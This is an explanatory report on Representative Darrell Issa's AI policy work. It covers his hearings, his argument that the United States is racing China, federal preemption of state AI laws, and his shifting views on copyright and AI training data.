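# Darrell Issa on AI regulation, copyright and federal preemption

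## What is Issa's role in AI policy, and why does he describe it as a race with China?

Darrell Issa is a Republican congressman from the San Diego area. Since 2023 he has chaired the House Judiciary subcommittee responsible for intellectual property, which added "Artificial Intelligence" to its name in 2025. He has done most of his AI work in that post, holding hearings on AI and copyright and introducing a bill against AI imitations of real people. He also wants a national AI policy instead of what he usually calls a "patchwork" of differing state laws, mainly because he believes the United States is in a race with China and could lose it by regulating too much.

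Before entering politics, Issa ran Directed Electronics, a maker of car alarms. CBS News's *GOP Rep. Darrell Issa of California says he will retire* describes him as one of the wealthiest members of Congress. He once chaired the Consumer Electronics Association, a trade body, according to Roll Call's *After redistricting, Issa joins the ranks of the retiring*. He first won a House seat in 2000, left after eighteen years and was elected again in 2020.

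He still draws on the company when he talks about AI. At a September 2025 hearing, transcribed in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), he described a young graduate who joined Directed Electronics when it kept running out of some products and overstocking others. The graduate put the inventory records into SuperCalc, an early spreadsheet program. Within weeks, Issa said, the firm had fewer shortages and was on course to save more than a million dollars a year. Better tools soon replaced SuperCalc. Issa seems to see AI similarly, as a business tool that changes too fast for anyone to plan around. He went on to say that not even technical experts, let alone lawmakers, can predict where it will be tomorrow.

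### The subcommittee and its hearings

The subcommittee has AI in its name, but its official remit doesn't list AI as a separate item. In *The Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet*, the House Judiciary Committee lists the administration of the federal courts, the rules of evidence and procedure, judicial ethics, copyright, patents, trademarks and information technology. Other committees, especially Energy and Commerce, also have claims to AI policy. Issa therefore mostly addresses AI through older bodies of law.

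The copyright dispute is about fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed uses of protected work and that courts decide case by case on four statutory factors. Federal courts have not yet settled whether it covers the training of AI models, as Giella (2026) reported in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*. Issa's bill, the Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act, would bring digital replicas under the federal trademark statute. Digital replicas are computer-generated imitations of a real person's voice, face or other identifying trait, though each bill defines them in its own way. Issa's campaign against the patchwork of state laws concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject.

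A subcommittee chair mainly controls the agenda. The chair can call hearings, choose most of the witnesses and press for a markup, the committee meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. A bill that clears the subcommittee still needs approval from the full Judiciary Committee, both chambers and the president. When Issa took the subcommittee to Los Angeles in 2024, he opened with a video built around the late Johnny Cash to show what AI imitation could do. He then told the senior Democrat, Hank Johnson of Georgia, that Johnson could choose the star when he became chair.

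Issa also served on the House's AI task force, and the Federalist Society's *Congress Elevates Interest in AI* traces a series of hearings on AI and intellectual property that he had begun before joining it. His main AI hearings as chair were these:

- May 2023: *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property: Part I*, on copyright in AI-generated works and in the material used for training.
- 19 October 2023: *IP and Strategic Competition with China: Part III—IP Theft, Cybersecurity, and AI*.
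- 2 February 2024: *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property: Part II—Identity in the Age of AI*, in Los Angeles.
- April 2024: *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property: Part III*, on inventions and creative works that people make with AI's help.
- 7 May 2025: *Protecting Our Edge: Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*.
- 18 September 2025: *AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?*, on state and national AI rules.
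- 30 June 2026: *A Midlife Crisis? IP and the Internet After 40*, on piracy, counterfeiting and abusive digital replicas.

### From theft to regulation

China is the subject of only one title in that list, but Issa brings it into much of the rest. His argument has changed over time. At the October 2023 hearing it was about theft, and he did not complain about American regulation in his opening statement. He said that the Chinese government was using AI to steal intellectual property and to "box off" real inventors from their own. He added that divisions of the Chinese military existed to take commercial secrets as well as military ones. He expected AI to overwhelm existing cybersecurity, so that AI would be fighting AI. He warned that if China won this "cyber-AI arms race", its power to steal and do harm would be permanent. He also said that American AI development had to be careful and ethical.

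The Democrats on the panel mostly agreed about the threat from China but drew a different lesson from it. Johnson agreed that the United States was ahead of most other nations and should lead, but he pointed out that the European Union had a draft AI law and even China had issued interim guidelines, while the United States stood out for having no basic rules. He wanted a multinational agreement on privacy and security that included China. Jerrold Nadler, then the senior Democrat on the full committee, described data as the raw material of AI. He accused Chinese entities of gathering it through theft, purchases from brokers and popular apps, while Beijing restricted exports of its own data. He thought common ground was still possible, for instance on climate change.

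By September 2025 Issa was using the rivalry with China to argue against heavy regulation. He made the case most fully in an opening statement that month, which described Americans as the innovators, the Chinese as "the duplicators" and the Europeans as "the regulators". His reasoning is roughly that China can copy whatever Americans invent, so the United States stays ahead only by inventing faster than China can copy. He said the country must innovate ten times faster than it regulates and stay at least months, possibly years, ahead of Chinese duplication, some of which now uses AI itself. In his view, conflicting rules make companies unsure what they may release, so they put the technology aside, and a country that regulates like Europe gives up its lead. He favors the "light touch" of the 1990s, when America led the internet revolution.

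He counted his own state among the offenders, calling California both the home of innovation and a new bastion of regulation.

### Can a duplicator win?

The United States can lose the race outright, as Issa fears, only if China can invent as well as copy. Suppose a pure copier needs a fixed time, say six months, to reproduce whatever the leader does. It stays six months behind, however fast or slowly the leader moves. If regulation halves the leader's pace, the gap in capability also halves, because six months of progress amounts to less. But the copier never passes the leader, because there is nothing ahead of the leader to copy.

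Issa has partly conceded this. In May 2025 he told the subcommittee that American investment in AI was approaching $1 trillion and that China had spent no more than a third as much, yet was already "neck to neck" with the United States. He said China's speed came "not merely" from investment in innovation but also from theft, reverse engineering and evasion of export controls. That claim leaves room for some Chinese invention, so it is more careful than his September slogan. In September he also insisted that the United States was ahead in both hardware and software, which is hard to reconcile with "neck to neck". Perhaps he changed his mind in four months, but it seems more likely that he adapted his description to each hearing's subject, which was theft in May and not spoiling a good position in September.

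At a hearing in May 2025, Issa attributed some of China's progress in AI to copying. He said that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had unsettled American developers that January, contained models "clearly" taken from OpenAI and others. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed. He said Chinese firms had harvested the outputs of American models without permission and used them to build their own for millions of dollars, when the originals cost a billion. In this technique, called distillation, a developer puts questions to a more advanced model and trains a new one on the answers. Jensen called it "straight-up stealing", but in the same reply he also called it "at minimum a legal gray area".

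Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked to respond to him. She agreed about the grey area and about the use of OpenAI's models, but said that many American developers distil too, and that distillation looked like one small part of a larger process at DeepSeek. She thought DeepSeek's engineers were "genuinely innovating" and that understating their work would be as much a mistake as exaggerating it. She said she had no inside information and that OpenAI was running its own investigation.

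Toner's account of what distillation can explain seems stronger. Answers from another company's model are useful training data, but somebody still has to design the new system and make it run cheaply. Later events have helped Issa on the scale of the copying. Legis1 reported that in 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI technology, through coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and ways around models' safeguards. If that is right, the practice goes well beyond the routine distillation that Toner described. But the accusation is about method and doesn't establish how much Chinese models owe to the stolen answers and how much to their own developers, and the "duplicators" claim depends on that proportion.

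How much of China's AI progress comes from copying matters for policy. If copying is the main danger, the obvious remedy is better security, and repealing a state AI law would not stop copying through proxy accounts. If Chinese developers are strong in their own right, the pace of American work matters more and Issa's worry about regulation is more persuasive, but his description of China is wrong.

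### Rules, secrets and students

Disclosure rules connect the two halves of Issa's case, because a law that forces companies to disclose how their models work could shorten the time a rival needs to copy them. This was his main point at the trade secrets hearing, where he said that Congress could not demand trade secrets or proprietary datasets "under the guise of transparency". He also did not trust protective orders to keep such material confidential, since they are only promises and people have often broken them.

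Toner thought the conflict between secrecy and openness was mostly avoidable. She testified that the models, the algorithms behind them and the training data most need to be kept secret. The public interest in openness concerns test results for dangerous capabilities, the goals that developers train models to pursue, how companies manage risk, and protection for whistleblowers. The two lists barely overlap, and where they do, companies could report to the government over secure channels or let independent auditors work inside their offices under non-disclosure agreements. Issa's doubt about promises applies to the auditors, but much less to published safety tests.

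Johnson's objection was broader. He compared AI firms to seedlings in the shade, which grow quickly towards the light but become brittle and prone to disease. He argued that minimum standards for cybersecurity and respect for other people's intellectual property would produce hardier companies.

A short exchange later that morning suggests that Issa does not oppose all regulation. Nicholas Andersen, a cybersecurity executive and former Marine, had said that on patrol in Iraq he never thought of body armour as burdensome regulation. Issa asked whether a man wearing every piece ever manufactured could still move fast enough to do his job. Andersen agreed that he could not, and said that requirements should match the conditions and the risk. Few people on either side would dispute that principle, but they disagree about how much regulation AI companies need.

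Issa has also warned that people carry knowledge abroad. In September 2025 he said that 300,000 Chinese students were studying in America and that most of them were being told to go home and bring what they had learned with them. He gave no source for either claim. In the same passage he called for bipartisan work to attract and keep "the best and the brightest", though he acknowledged that his subcommittee has no jurisdiction over immigration. By his reasoning, America gains when students stay and loses when they leave, which favours easier visas for at least some of the people he was warning about.

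Democrats had already made this point in May. Johnson cited a study that found immigrants had founded or cofounded 28 of the top 43 American AI companies, and he criticised the Trump administration for trying to revoke student visas. Jensen, who shared Issa's view of DeepSeek, said that losing visa holders would leave him with one of his three employees. Toner added that Chinese recruitment programmes were taking advantage of researchers' doubts about their future in the United States. Issa, one of President Trump's most vocal supporters, did not criticise the administration's visa policy in his September remarks on talent.

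### His departure

Issa is leaving Congress, so his work on AI policy there will end with his term on 3 January 2027. In November 2025 California voters approved Proposition 50, a new congressional map that CalMatters reported was meant to win Democrats up to five more House seats. By Roll Call's figures, it changed Issa's district from one that Trump had carried by 15 points to one that Kamala Harris would have carried by 3. He considered running in Texas but decided against it, and declared in December that he was "not quitting on California". He ended his campaign in March 2026, on the day of the filing deadline.

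Jim Desmond, the Republican Issa endorsed, lost the seat to Marni von Wilpert, a Democratic member of the San Diego City Council, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Marni von Wilpert wins election to U.S. House* (2026). Democrats also took the House with at least 258 of its 435 seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). MLex's *US midterm elections reshape congressional IP leadership, cloud patent reform prospects* reports that they will control the Senate too.

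The majority party chairs every House committee and subcommittee, so a Democrat, who has not yet been chosen, will replace Issa as subcommittee chair in January. Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the full Judiciary Committee, will instead lead the House Republicans, as Jahangir and Jackson (2026) noted in *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe's Digital Regulations?*. Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the committee's senior Democrat, is asking colleagues to make him chair, according to Political Wire's *Raskin Asks Colleagues to Support Him as Judiciary Chair* (2026).

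At the May 2025 hearing, Raskin agreed that Congress must protect American trade secrets from China and called intellectual property a value both parties share. This suggests that those parts of Issa's case might outlast him. Raskin did not agree that a foreign threat excuses AI companies from their responsibilities to consumers and other rights holders.

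## Why does he oppose separate state AI laws, and what would he leave to the states?

Issa opposes separate state AI laws because, he argues, a company building one product for the whole country can't plan around fifty sets of rules. He made this case most fully at the 18 September 2025 hearing *AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?* By the end of the hearing, he had also accepted several limits on what Congress should override, which would leave the states more authority than his opening statement suggested.

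### A thousand bills, about a hundred laws

According to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, Issa said that all fifty states had "implemented some form of AI regulation", with about a thousand pieces of legislation among them. He said that if this continued, it would create "a patchwork of indecision by the AI industry" and delay products.

The thousand is a count of bills, most of which never became law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the subcommittee that more than a thousand AI bills were pending, almost 50 of them in California and nearly three times as many in New York. Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork of indecision’ from state AI laws* (2025) cites a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures. Every state and territory introduced AI bills that year, but only 38 states adopted or enacted any. They passed about 100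 laws in all, or roughly one bill in ten.

Many of those laws can't conflict, because they deal with different things. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, mentioned a New Hampshire ban on deepfakes of election candidates and a Nevada ban on using AI to provide mental healthcare, both of which a company can obey.

Issa singled out California, which he said was rivalling the European Union in its eagerness to regulate. His longest example was about electricity. He had visited an Apple data centre near Sparks, Nevada, which once switched to its own generators so that Nevada could export power to California and prevent a blackout. He said California could not host such centres itself. This example may be a fair criticism of the state's power supply, but it isn't evidence about AI laws.

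Two California Democrats answered him by pointing to the state's record. Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, said that 32 of the top 50 AI companies were based in California. Ted Lieu listed Apple, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia and said the state did "pretty darn well with the laws that we have". *Californication of AI?* (2025), published that day by the California Governor's Office, made the same point. Issa replied only that both halves of the hearing's title reflected California's place as the home of AI innovation.

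The companies' success is good evidence that California's existing technology laws did not drive them out. It is weaker evidence about laws on training advanced models, since the main bill, SB 53, had passed the legislature only days earlier and still needed the governor's signature. A company that left California might also still have to follow such a law if it wanted to sell there.

### One model for fifty states

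Hank Johnson compared state AI laws to speed limits, which change from state to state as he drives between Georgia and Washington. Thierer preferred to compare them to aviation rules, since nobody wants an aircraft that has to change at every border. Much of the dispute depends on which comparison fits, because a driver can obey each state's limit in turn, but a company that trains one large model for everyone can't easily do the same.

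Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, built his testimony on this difference. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court let California set housing standards for pigs whose meat is sold there. Frazier accepted that farmers can build new pens, but said that training a second frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose systems) to suit one state would be "a billion dollar undertaking". A company would train one model to the strictest state's standard instead, so people elsewhere would live under rules made by legislators they could not vote out. Frazier would let states regulate how AI is used within their borders, for instance in schools and hospitals, but have only the federal government regulate its development.

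Lieu, although a critic of the moratorium, gave the clearest example of the problem. In his example, a company with one model must work out what to do when one state requires no testing, another requires testing, a third lists 27 areas to test and a fourth lists 35, with detailed disclosures. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis and the panel's main opponent of preemption, conceded that this would be "very challenging". He said he objected only to broad preemption and would welcome a reasonable federal AI statute.

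The requirements in Lieu's example don't strictly conflict, because the company could test in every area on every list. It would have to pay for all that testing, and the most demanding legislature would in effect decide for the country. State laws truly conflict only when one forbids what another requires, and Issa gave no example of this. Frazier's argument therefore seems stronger than Issa's, but it justifies less. It supports federal rules for training models but gives little reason to remove state laws on deepfakes or therapy.

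The argument about small firms has a similar problem. Frazier cited research suggesting that a startup with a monthly budget of about $55,000 might pay outside lawyers $6,000 just to change a privacy policy. That is a real burden, but few startups train frontier models. Most build on other companies' models, so the state laws that cost them money are mainly laws about use, which Frazier would leave in place.

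The Democrats also defended variety in state laws for its own sake. Jamie Raskin called himself "a quilt person" and said that a patchwork is what federalism looks like. States had laws on child labour, minimum wages and clean water before Congress did, and Congress learned from them. Richards credited states with requiring website privacy policies and notice of data breaches, and with regulating facial recognition. He said that without such laws, people would still be afraid to give Amazon their credit card numbers. That claim is hard to test, but states did act on these subjects while Congress mostly didn't. Frazier replied that Justice Brandeis, who popularised the idea of states as laboratories, had wanted experiments "without risk" to the rest of the country.

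Raskin asked Richards whether Congress had ever preempted state laws without replacing them, and Richards couldn't think of a case. Thierer had earlier named a partial example, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred state taxes on internet access and created no federal tax in their place. That law cost states revenue, but it did not remove rules that protected their residents from injury.

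### The limits Issa accepted

Press accounts featured Issa's criticism of the states. Route Fifty put "patchwork of indecision" in its headline, and Bloomberg Government's *‘Californication’ of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025) quoted his warning about a "patchwork of conflicting state laws". He made his concessions later in the hearing.

The first was to Lofgren, who agreed that the European approach was wrong and had criticised an earlier California bill for reaching into national security. But she objected to preempting state laws when Congress had nothing ready to replace them. Issa said he completely agreed about the need to act, and that preempting "without a solution" would "not be well received", which was as much a political prediction as a principle. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had co-chaired the House's AI task force, later put the condition more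 firmly. In Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026), he said that preemption and federal rules should come "in the same piece of legislation".

Thierer wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to help set national standards, but Lofgren said the Trump administration's cost-cutters had "eviscerated" the agency. Issa did not answer her objection.

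Issa made his other concessions in his closing questions. He said Congress had to make sure that preemption did not disturb existing state laws, such as product liability law. He drew a comparison with a man who strikes someone while on foot, then on horseback, then in a car. Injury law covered each new way of getting around without major changes, and Congress preempted none of it. In the room were several parents whose children had died or been harmed after using chatbots or other online services. Issa told them that no law he supported should block the lawsuits available to families like theirs. He also got David Bray of the Stimson Center, another think tank, to agree that where federal law gives an injured person no right to sue, state law must provide one.

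Issa was clearest that Washington should set the rules for ingestion, the taking in of material to train a model, as distinct from output, what the finished model produces. He said that fifty states and, by his count, 210 countries could not easily each set their own rules for ingestion. He wanted the federal government to lead on standards, particularly for patents, copyright and other intellectual property, and to speak to other countries with a single voice.

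Ingestion is narrower than Frazier's "development", which also covers how a company tests a model, designs its safeguards and protects it from theft. It is also the least controversial part for Issa to claim for the federal government, because copyright and patent law are already federal. His distinction doesn't settle the harder question of who should govern the rest of development.

Issa asked Richards whether protecting the common law, the law judges make through their decisions, would be enough to let states keep protecting their citizens. Richards said states should also be free to experiment with their own laws. "I fully agree with you," Issa replied. If he meant that literally, he gave up most of the case against a patchwork of state laws. He probably meant only laws that don't dictate how companies build their models, but he did not say so.

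### Why preemption could reach the courts

Johnson's main objection was that a law aimed at state AI statutes could also eliminate claims that do not depend on any statute. The most important of these is negligence, which lets an injured person sue someone who failed to take reasonable care, even if no legislature has considered the product.

Johnson relied on *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court case about a balloon catheter that burst during a patient's heart procedure. A federal statute barred states from adding their own "requirements" for medical devices of that kind. The court held that a duty of care enforced through a lawsuit is also a requirement, so the statute blocked the patient's negligence and product liability claims. Johnson concluded that if Congress preempts state AI laws, it also preempts the common law unless it says otherwise.

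Issa presumed the opposite. He suggested that common law survives unless Congress "expressly" overrides it, and Frazier agreed that only "very clear language" would remove it. *Riegel* counts against that view, since the statute's preemption clause never mentioned common law. But Johnson went too far when he said that preemption would eliminate these claims "in almost every scenario". In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the court allowed a suit over a boat engine although federal law barred states from enforcing their own "law or regulation" on boat safety. The justices thought that phrase most naturally meant statutes and rules. The boating statute also had a clause preserving common-law liability.

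So the outcome depends on the wording, and ambiguous wording burdens injured people even when they eventually win. Richards warned that technology companies could raise broad preemption as a defence in every case, and that courts would spend years working out its boundaries. A family suing over a child's death would have to argue about whether federal law blocks the suit before it could argue about what the chatbot did.

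The remedy is a savings clause, a provision stating which state laws and claims a federal law leaves in force. Issa came close to asking for one when he spoke of carving "around any question of common law preemption". Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a bill whose savings clause protects any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". The reference to general laws matters because some of the families suing chatbot companies also rely on state statutes against deceptive trade practices. A clause that preserved only common law would leave those claims open to preemption.

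### Three state rules under Issa's limits

Issa's patchwork argument best fits laws like a state requirement that developers test new models for dangerous capabilities before release. None of his limits on preemption would protect such a requirement, because it isn't common law or a general statute like product liability, and it gives no injured person a right to sue. His reply to Lofgren suggests only that Congress should enact something in its place. He did not say whether that would have to be a federal testing requirement or whether a weaker duty, such as publishing a safety report, would be enough.

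Frazier would let states restrict how teachers use AI in schools. So would Richards, who said states should lead on the "deployment of AI rather than generation of AI". Issa would probably agree, given his answer to Richards about experiments. But his stated limits protect existing laws and lawsuits, which would not include a new statute about AI in classrooms, and he made no exception for such laws when he counted a thousand bills.

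The third case is a negligence suit by parents who say a chatbot encouraged their child to self-harm. Issa clearly wanted to allow such suits. The parents may argue that the company was careless in how it trained the model or tested it before release. If they win, other developers will change their training to avoid the same liability, and a jury in one state will have influenced a product sold in all of them. Allowing negligence suits therefore keeps some of the patchwork of state rules. Courts in every state apply the same broad standard of reasonable care, but they can disagree about whether a company met it. Issa didn't discuss this, but his promise to the families suggests he would accept it.

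The boundary between development and use is also less clear than the witnesses suggested. Frazier himself complained about a California bill that would have required AI companions for children to put factual accuracy above the user's preferences, and asked who would decide whether Santa is real. A companion chatbot is a use of AI, but complying with the bill might require retraining the underlying model.

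### The moratorium and the bills that followed

The 2025 moratorium, which would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, was preemption without a solution. Issa voted for the House tax and spending bill that contained it, which passed in May 2025 by 215 votes to 214, but a vote on such a large package is weak evidence of his view on one provision. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the proposal covered state laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models and systems, and shrank to a five-year compromise before the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed it. Issa's remark to Lofgren came less than three months after that defeat and seems to reflect a lesson he drew from it.

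He told her he hoped the hearing would launch bipartisan legislation. The preemption proposals that followed came from other people, and Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican on Issa's subcommittee, had already introduced one two days before the hearing. *Baumgartner Introduces Bill to Codify Trump Executive Order* (2025), from Baumgartner's office, describes a five-year moratorium on new state and local AI mandates that would preserve basic consumer protection laws. Neither Issa nor anyone else cosponsored the bill, according to AIP's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act of 2025* (2025).

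In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to identify state laws too burdensome for AI developers. The following March, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended that Congress set one national standard instead of "fifty discordant ones". States would keep their general laws, including those on fraud and consumer protection, and their control over zoning and their own use of AI, including in public education. They could not regulate AI development, or unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it.

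Most of this fits what Issa had said. The school rule would probably survive and the testing mandate would not. But the framework would also stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If Congress applied that to civil suits, it could block some of the claims Issa said he wanted to protect, such as a claim against a developer whose model helped a fraudster. The parents' chatbot case is safer because their complaint is about the product itself.

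In the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), five House Republican leaders and committee chairs, including Jim Jordan of Judiciary, promised to work on the plan. Issa was not among them, but a subcommittee chair normally would not be. He does not appear to have made his own statement.

The proposal closest to his stated position came in June 2026, when Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office, the draft expressly exempts general laws, "common law remedies" and laws on AI use or deployment, which would give Johnson the savings clause he wanted. In return, the draft would create the federal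 rules Lofgren wanted: the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations.

Some state laws would still be hard to classify. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft to have the most effect on laws about frontier models, such as California's SB 53, which was already law by then. It thinks a chatbot law would be harder to classify if it required changes to a model before release.

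The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists four other members who joined the release, three of them from Issa's party or state. Issa was not one of them, and he seems to have said nothing publicly about the draft. He might have disliked its audits, which would require developers to show auditors unredacted material, though developers could set security conditions. He had told the trade secrets hearing that he did not trust promises of confidentiality.

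Part of the draft has since become a separate bill. In July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By September lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, though McDaniel (2026) cautioned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that the process might be slow. Issa does not appear to have commented publicly on the FRONTIER Act.

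## Where does he stand on training AI with copyrighted works?

Issa does not appear to have said whether training an AI model on copyrighted works is fair use, and his remarks have pointed in both directions. At a 2023 hearing he suggested that AI companies might owe something to the copyright industry as a whole. At another in June 2026 he said that the right to learn from what is on the internet was "not in controversy". He ended the 2026 hearing by promising to move bills on piracy and digital replicas, but did not mention one on training.

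### The legal question

To train a model on a book, a developer has to copy it, and copying without permission normally infringes copyright unless it is fair use. To decide whether a use is fair, courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the original work; how much of it the user took; and the effect on the work's market, including markets the owner could still develop.

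Most of the argument about AI concerns purpose and market effect. A use is "transformative" if, roughly, it does something new with the work instead of replacing it. The market effect is what the owner loses, which may include licence fees AI companies would otherwise have paid.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the ruling depended partly on where the copies came from. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded millions more from pirate sites. In June 2025, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held that the training was fair use because the model learned from the books in order to produce new text. He also allowed Anthropic to scan the books it had bought. But he found that a plan to train on some of the pirated copies later did not excuse keeping them in a permanent library, since each one replaced a copy the company could have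 bought.

Anthropic then agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle the case, according to PPC Land's *Congress introduces subpoena rights for AI trained content*. IAPP's *Fair use or free ride* suggests that fair use in AI cases may depend heavily on how developers obtain their material.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. The judge thought that models could flood a market with competing works, which might often defeat a fair use defence, so authors with better evidence could win a similar case. A year later, a witness at Issa's June 2026 hearing said more than a hundred cases were pending.

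### "Middle ground" in 2023

Issa held his first hearing on the subject on 17 May 2023. According to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, he contrasted Spain, which he thought was heading for a very restrictive rule, with Japan, which apparently treated anything used for training as free of copyright restrictions. He wanted neither approach and hoped for a "middle ground" that respected existing copyright law and let generative AI flourish. He also said the technology needed far more data than exists outside copyright. He said the statement he read was "a hybrid of GPT and my staff", so his questions are probably a better guide to his views.

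Ashley Irwin, president of the Society of Composers and Lyricists, asked for consent, credit and compensation. Issa discussed credit and compensation with Dan Navarro, a songwriter. Credit seemed fairly easy to Issa, since Congress could require a searchable index of the works in a training set. Payment was harder, and he asked how anyone would divide the money among a billion copyrighted works. Navarro wanted free-market negotiation and opposed a compulsory licence, under which the owner is paid but can't refuse permission.

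Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought dividing the money was close to hopeless. A streaming service can count plays, but nobody can tell how much of a model's output is due to Stephen King and how much to a Reddit user. He said that if companies paid by volume instead, everyone would get a cheque for two cents.

That figure depends on the size of the fund and of the contribution. Callison-Burch put the training data of a large language model at about a trillion words. If a developer divided $1 billion equally among those words, it would pay a tenth of a cent for each. A writer would get two cents for a 20-word post and $100 for a 100,000-word book. That is a poor return on a book, and bigger datasets would reduce it further, but it is enough to make the scheme worth discussing.

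Issa compared training AI to teaching a student whose textbooks are paid for once, and who can then use what they taught without paying again. Sy Damle, a copyright lawyer and former general counsel of the Copyright Office, thought the analogy was close, and said that machines need billions of works because they learn less efficiently than people. Issa answered that being "a bad student" was no reason not to pay for the material.

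He went further in his closing remarks, saying that even if nobody could trace a use to a single artist, it didn't follow that ingestion "should not somehow go to the benefit of the copyright industry". He compared the problem to orphan works, whose owners can't be found, and said that people don't get to use those completely for free. He acknowledged that the law provided no such remedy but said that it could provide one.

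This is the closest Issa has come to proposing payment for training. It would not have satisfied Navarro, who would lose his right to refuse and might never receive the money if it went to the industry as a whole. Issa does not appear to have turned the idea into a bill.

### Who can find out what a model was trained on?

Creators can't demand payment for a use they don't know about. Jamie Raskin learned that Anthropic had used three of his books only when he was notified by postcard that he was entitled to part of the *Bartz* settlement.

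Issa seemed sympathetic to this problem in September 2023, when he questioned Shira Perlmutter, then head of the Copyright Office. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of the U.S. Copyright Office* (2023), he said three AI developers had told him it would be relatively easy to record which ingested material a model had used, if they wrote that into the code. He asked whether the United States should require such records, "like Europe", and make them available to litigators. Perlmutter saw a strong argument for some transparency. Issa also asked her whether fair use was dramatically different once it produced revenue. She said courts consider commercial use, but it doesn't decide the case.

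If the developers' assurance referred to tracing each output to its sources, it is hard to reconcile with Callison-Burch's testimony. Listing what went into the training set is much simpler, and Callison-Burch had said that keeping such records was common practice. A list would also be enough for many copyright owners to decide whether to sue.

In May 2025, Issa opposed making companies disclose proprietary datasets, which sounded different from his earlier position. The two positions are compatible if companies have to name the works they used but can keep the datasets secret. He does not seem to have drawn that distinction, so the change looks more like a shift towards the developers.

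The TRAIN Act would test his position. Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the House bill in January 2026 (Sheppard Mullin, *New House Bill On AI Transparency Aims To Pull Back The Curtain*, 2026). It would let copyright owners who believe in good faith that a developer used their work obtain a subpoena for the training records, but it would not decide whether that use was fair use.

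The bill resembles what Issa asked Perlmutter about, particularly the part about litigators. His later distrust of confidentiality promises is a reason for him to oppose the bill, because a company would have to hand over records to people who may be about to sue it. He did not mention the bill at the June 2026 hearing, even though Hank Johnson asked a witness there whether developers should have to disclose their datasets, and she said yes.

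### The right to read

Issa has been clearer about protecting works made with AI than about training AI on copyrighted works. His opening statement at the April 2024 hearing was about people who create with AI's help. According to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, he promised to be "forward leaning" in protecting their work and used a Billy Joel music video as his example. Sandra Aistars, a law professor at George Mason University, said that if the law denies copyright to such works, AI companies can immediately train on them without asking anyone.

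Issa returned to AI training at the hearing *A Midlife Crisis? IP and the Internet After 40* on 30 June 2026. The main witness on the subject was Bhamati Viswanathan, who teaches copyright at Suffolk University and is a fellow at Columbia Law School. According to Rev's transcript, *Actor Sean Astin Testifies in IP Protection Hearing*, she argued that people pay for the materials they train on, or borrow them from a library that has paid, and that AI companies should do the same. Film-makers already routinely license songs and other works from each other. For small creators who can't negotiate with a technology company, she suggested the model of ASCAP and BMI, which collect royalties for large numbers of musicians.

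Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, asked how giving a book to a model differed from giving one to her. She said it didn't, but that the companies had taken these books from the internet, sometimes from pirate sites, rather than being given them.

Gooden yielded the rest of his time to Issa, who set out his own view, mostly as questions. He began with "the absolute right to read", which he thought nobody disputed. He then asked whether a company should pay for copyrighted material much as a person buys a book, and called that "fairly straightforward", since a book has its price on the cover. He said the harder question was whether Congress should look at output more than input. Some output, he said, looks nothing like the material that went in and is "a result of learning", while some is similar to it or reproduces a person's likeness. He noted that no current bill set such a standard for companies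 that ingest works.

If Issa meant this as a position, it is close to the result in *Bartz*, where developers may train freely on books they buy but may not pirate them. It would require much less of developers than his 2023 idea. A company might buy a novel once for $20 and use it to train a model with millions of users. Viswanathan wanted companies to pay for a licence to train, which is separate from the price of a copy.

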